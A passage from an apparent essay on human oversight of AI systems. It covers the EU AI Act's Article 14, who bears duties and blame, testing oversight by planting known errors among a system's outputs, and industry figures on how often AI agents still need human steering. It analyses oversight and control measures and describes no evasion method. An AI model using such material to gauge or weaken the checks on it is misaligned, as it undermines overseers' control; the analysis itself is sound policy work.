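The Act also bears on Douer and Meyer's third premise, that the operator keeps the duties and the blame. It places duties on the companies that provide and use the systems, and it requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't make an overseer personally liable for whatever the system does. Employers, courts and the public may still blame her, as the studies of blame suggest they often would, but an employer can reduce this risk. For example, it could make her answerable for stopping the system when specified warning signs appear, and not for every wrong output. A mismatch between duties and influence can therefore be corrected by narrowing the overseer's duties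 as well as by increasing her influence.

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, including a delay to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The duty to make oversight possible would achieve little if companies never tested whether the oversight worked. A company could formally satisfy much of Article 14 with a stop button and a training course. Planting known errors among a system's outputs and counting how many the overseers catch would give better evidence of working oversight than either the paperwork or the human share.

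### How much people still steer AI agents

Data from AI companies give some idea of how much work people still do alongside the most capable systems. Google DeepMind's AI wrote most of the company's production code in autumn 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

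None of these figures measures the human share. Google DeepMind's 88 percent figure covers all changes that involved a person, regardless of how much that person affected the outcome. Suppose an agent proposes accepting half of all code changes and rejecting the rest. It decides 12 percent of them alone, and people have the final say on the other 88 percent. The human share could then be 0, if people always follow the agent's proposals, 0.88, if their decisions are unrelated to those proposals, or anything in between.

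Real code changes also have far more than two possible outcomes. An engineer who writes one sentence of instructions may determine the purpose of a thousand lines, while another who renames a hundred variables may change nothing important. The second engineer would get more credit if entropy were calculated from the text of the code. To get a useful share, a company would have to record a simpler outcome, such as whether a change went into the product, and what the agent would have done if nobody had intervened.

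OpenAI's figures instead measure how often an agent succeeds alone. They don't show how much of the remaining work a person did after an agent failed, and even when an agent succeeded, people had chosen the task and handed it over. Still, the rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months suggests that human involvement in the middle of such tasks is shrinking quickly. The gap between 79 and 25 percent suggests that it is shrinking unevenly, so a single rule about when a person must step in would suit some of this work much better than the rest.
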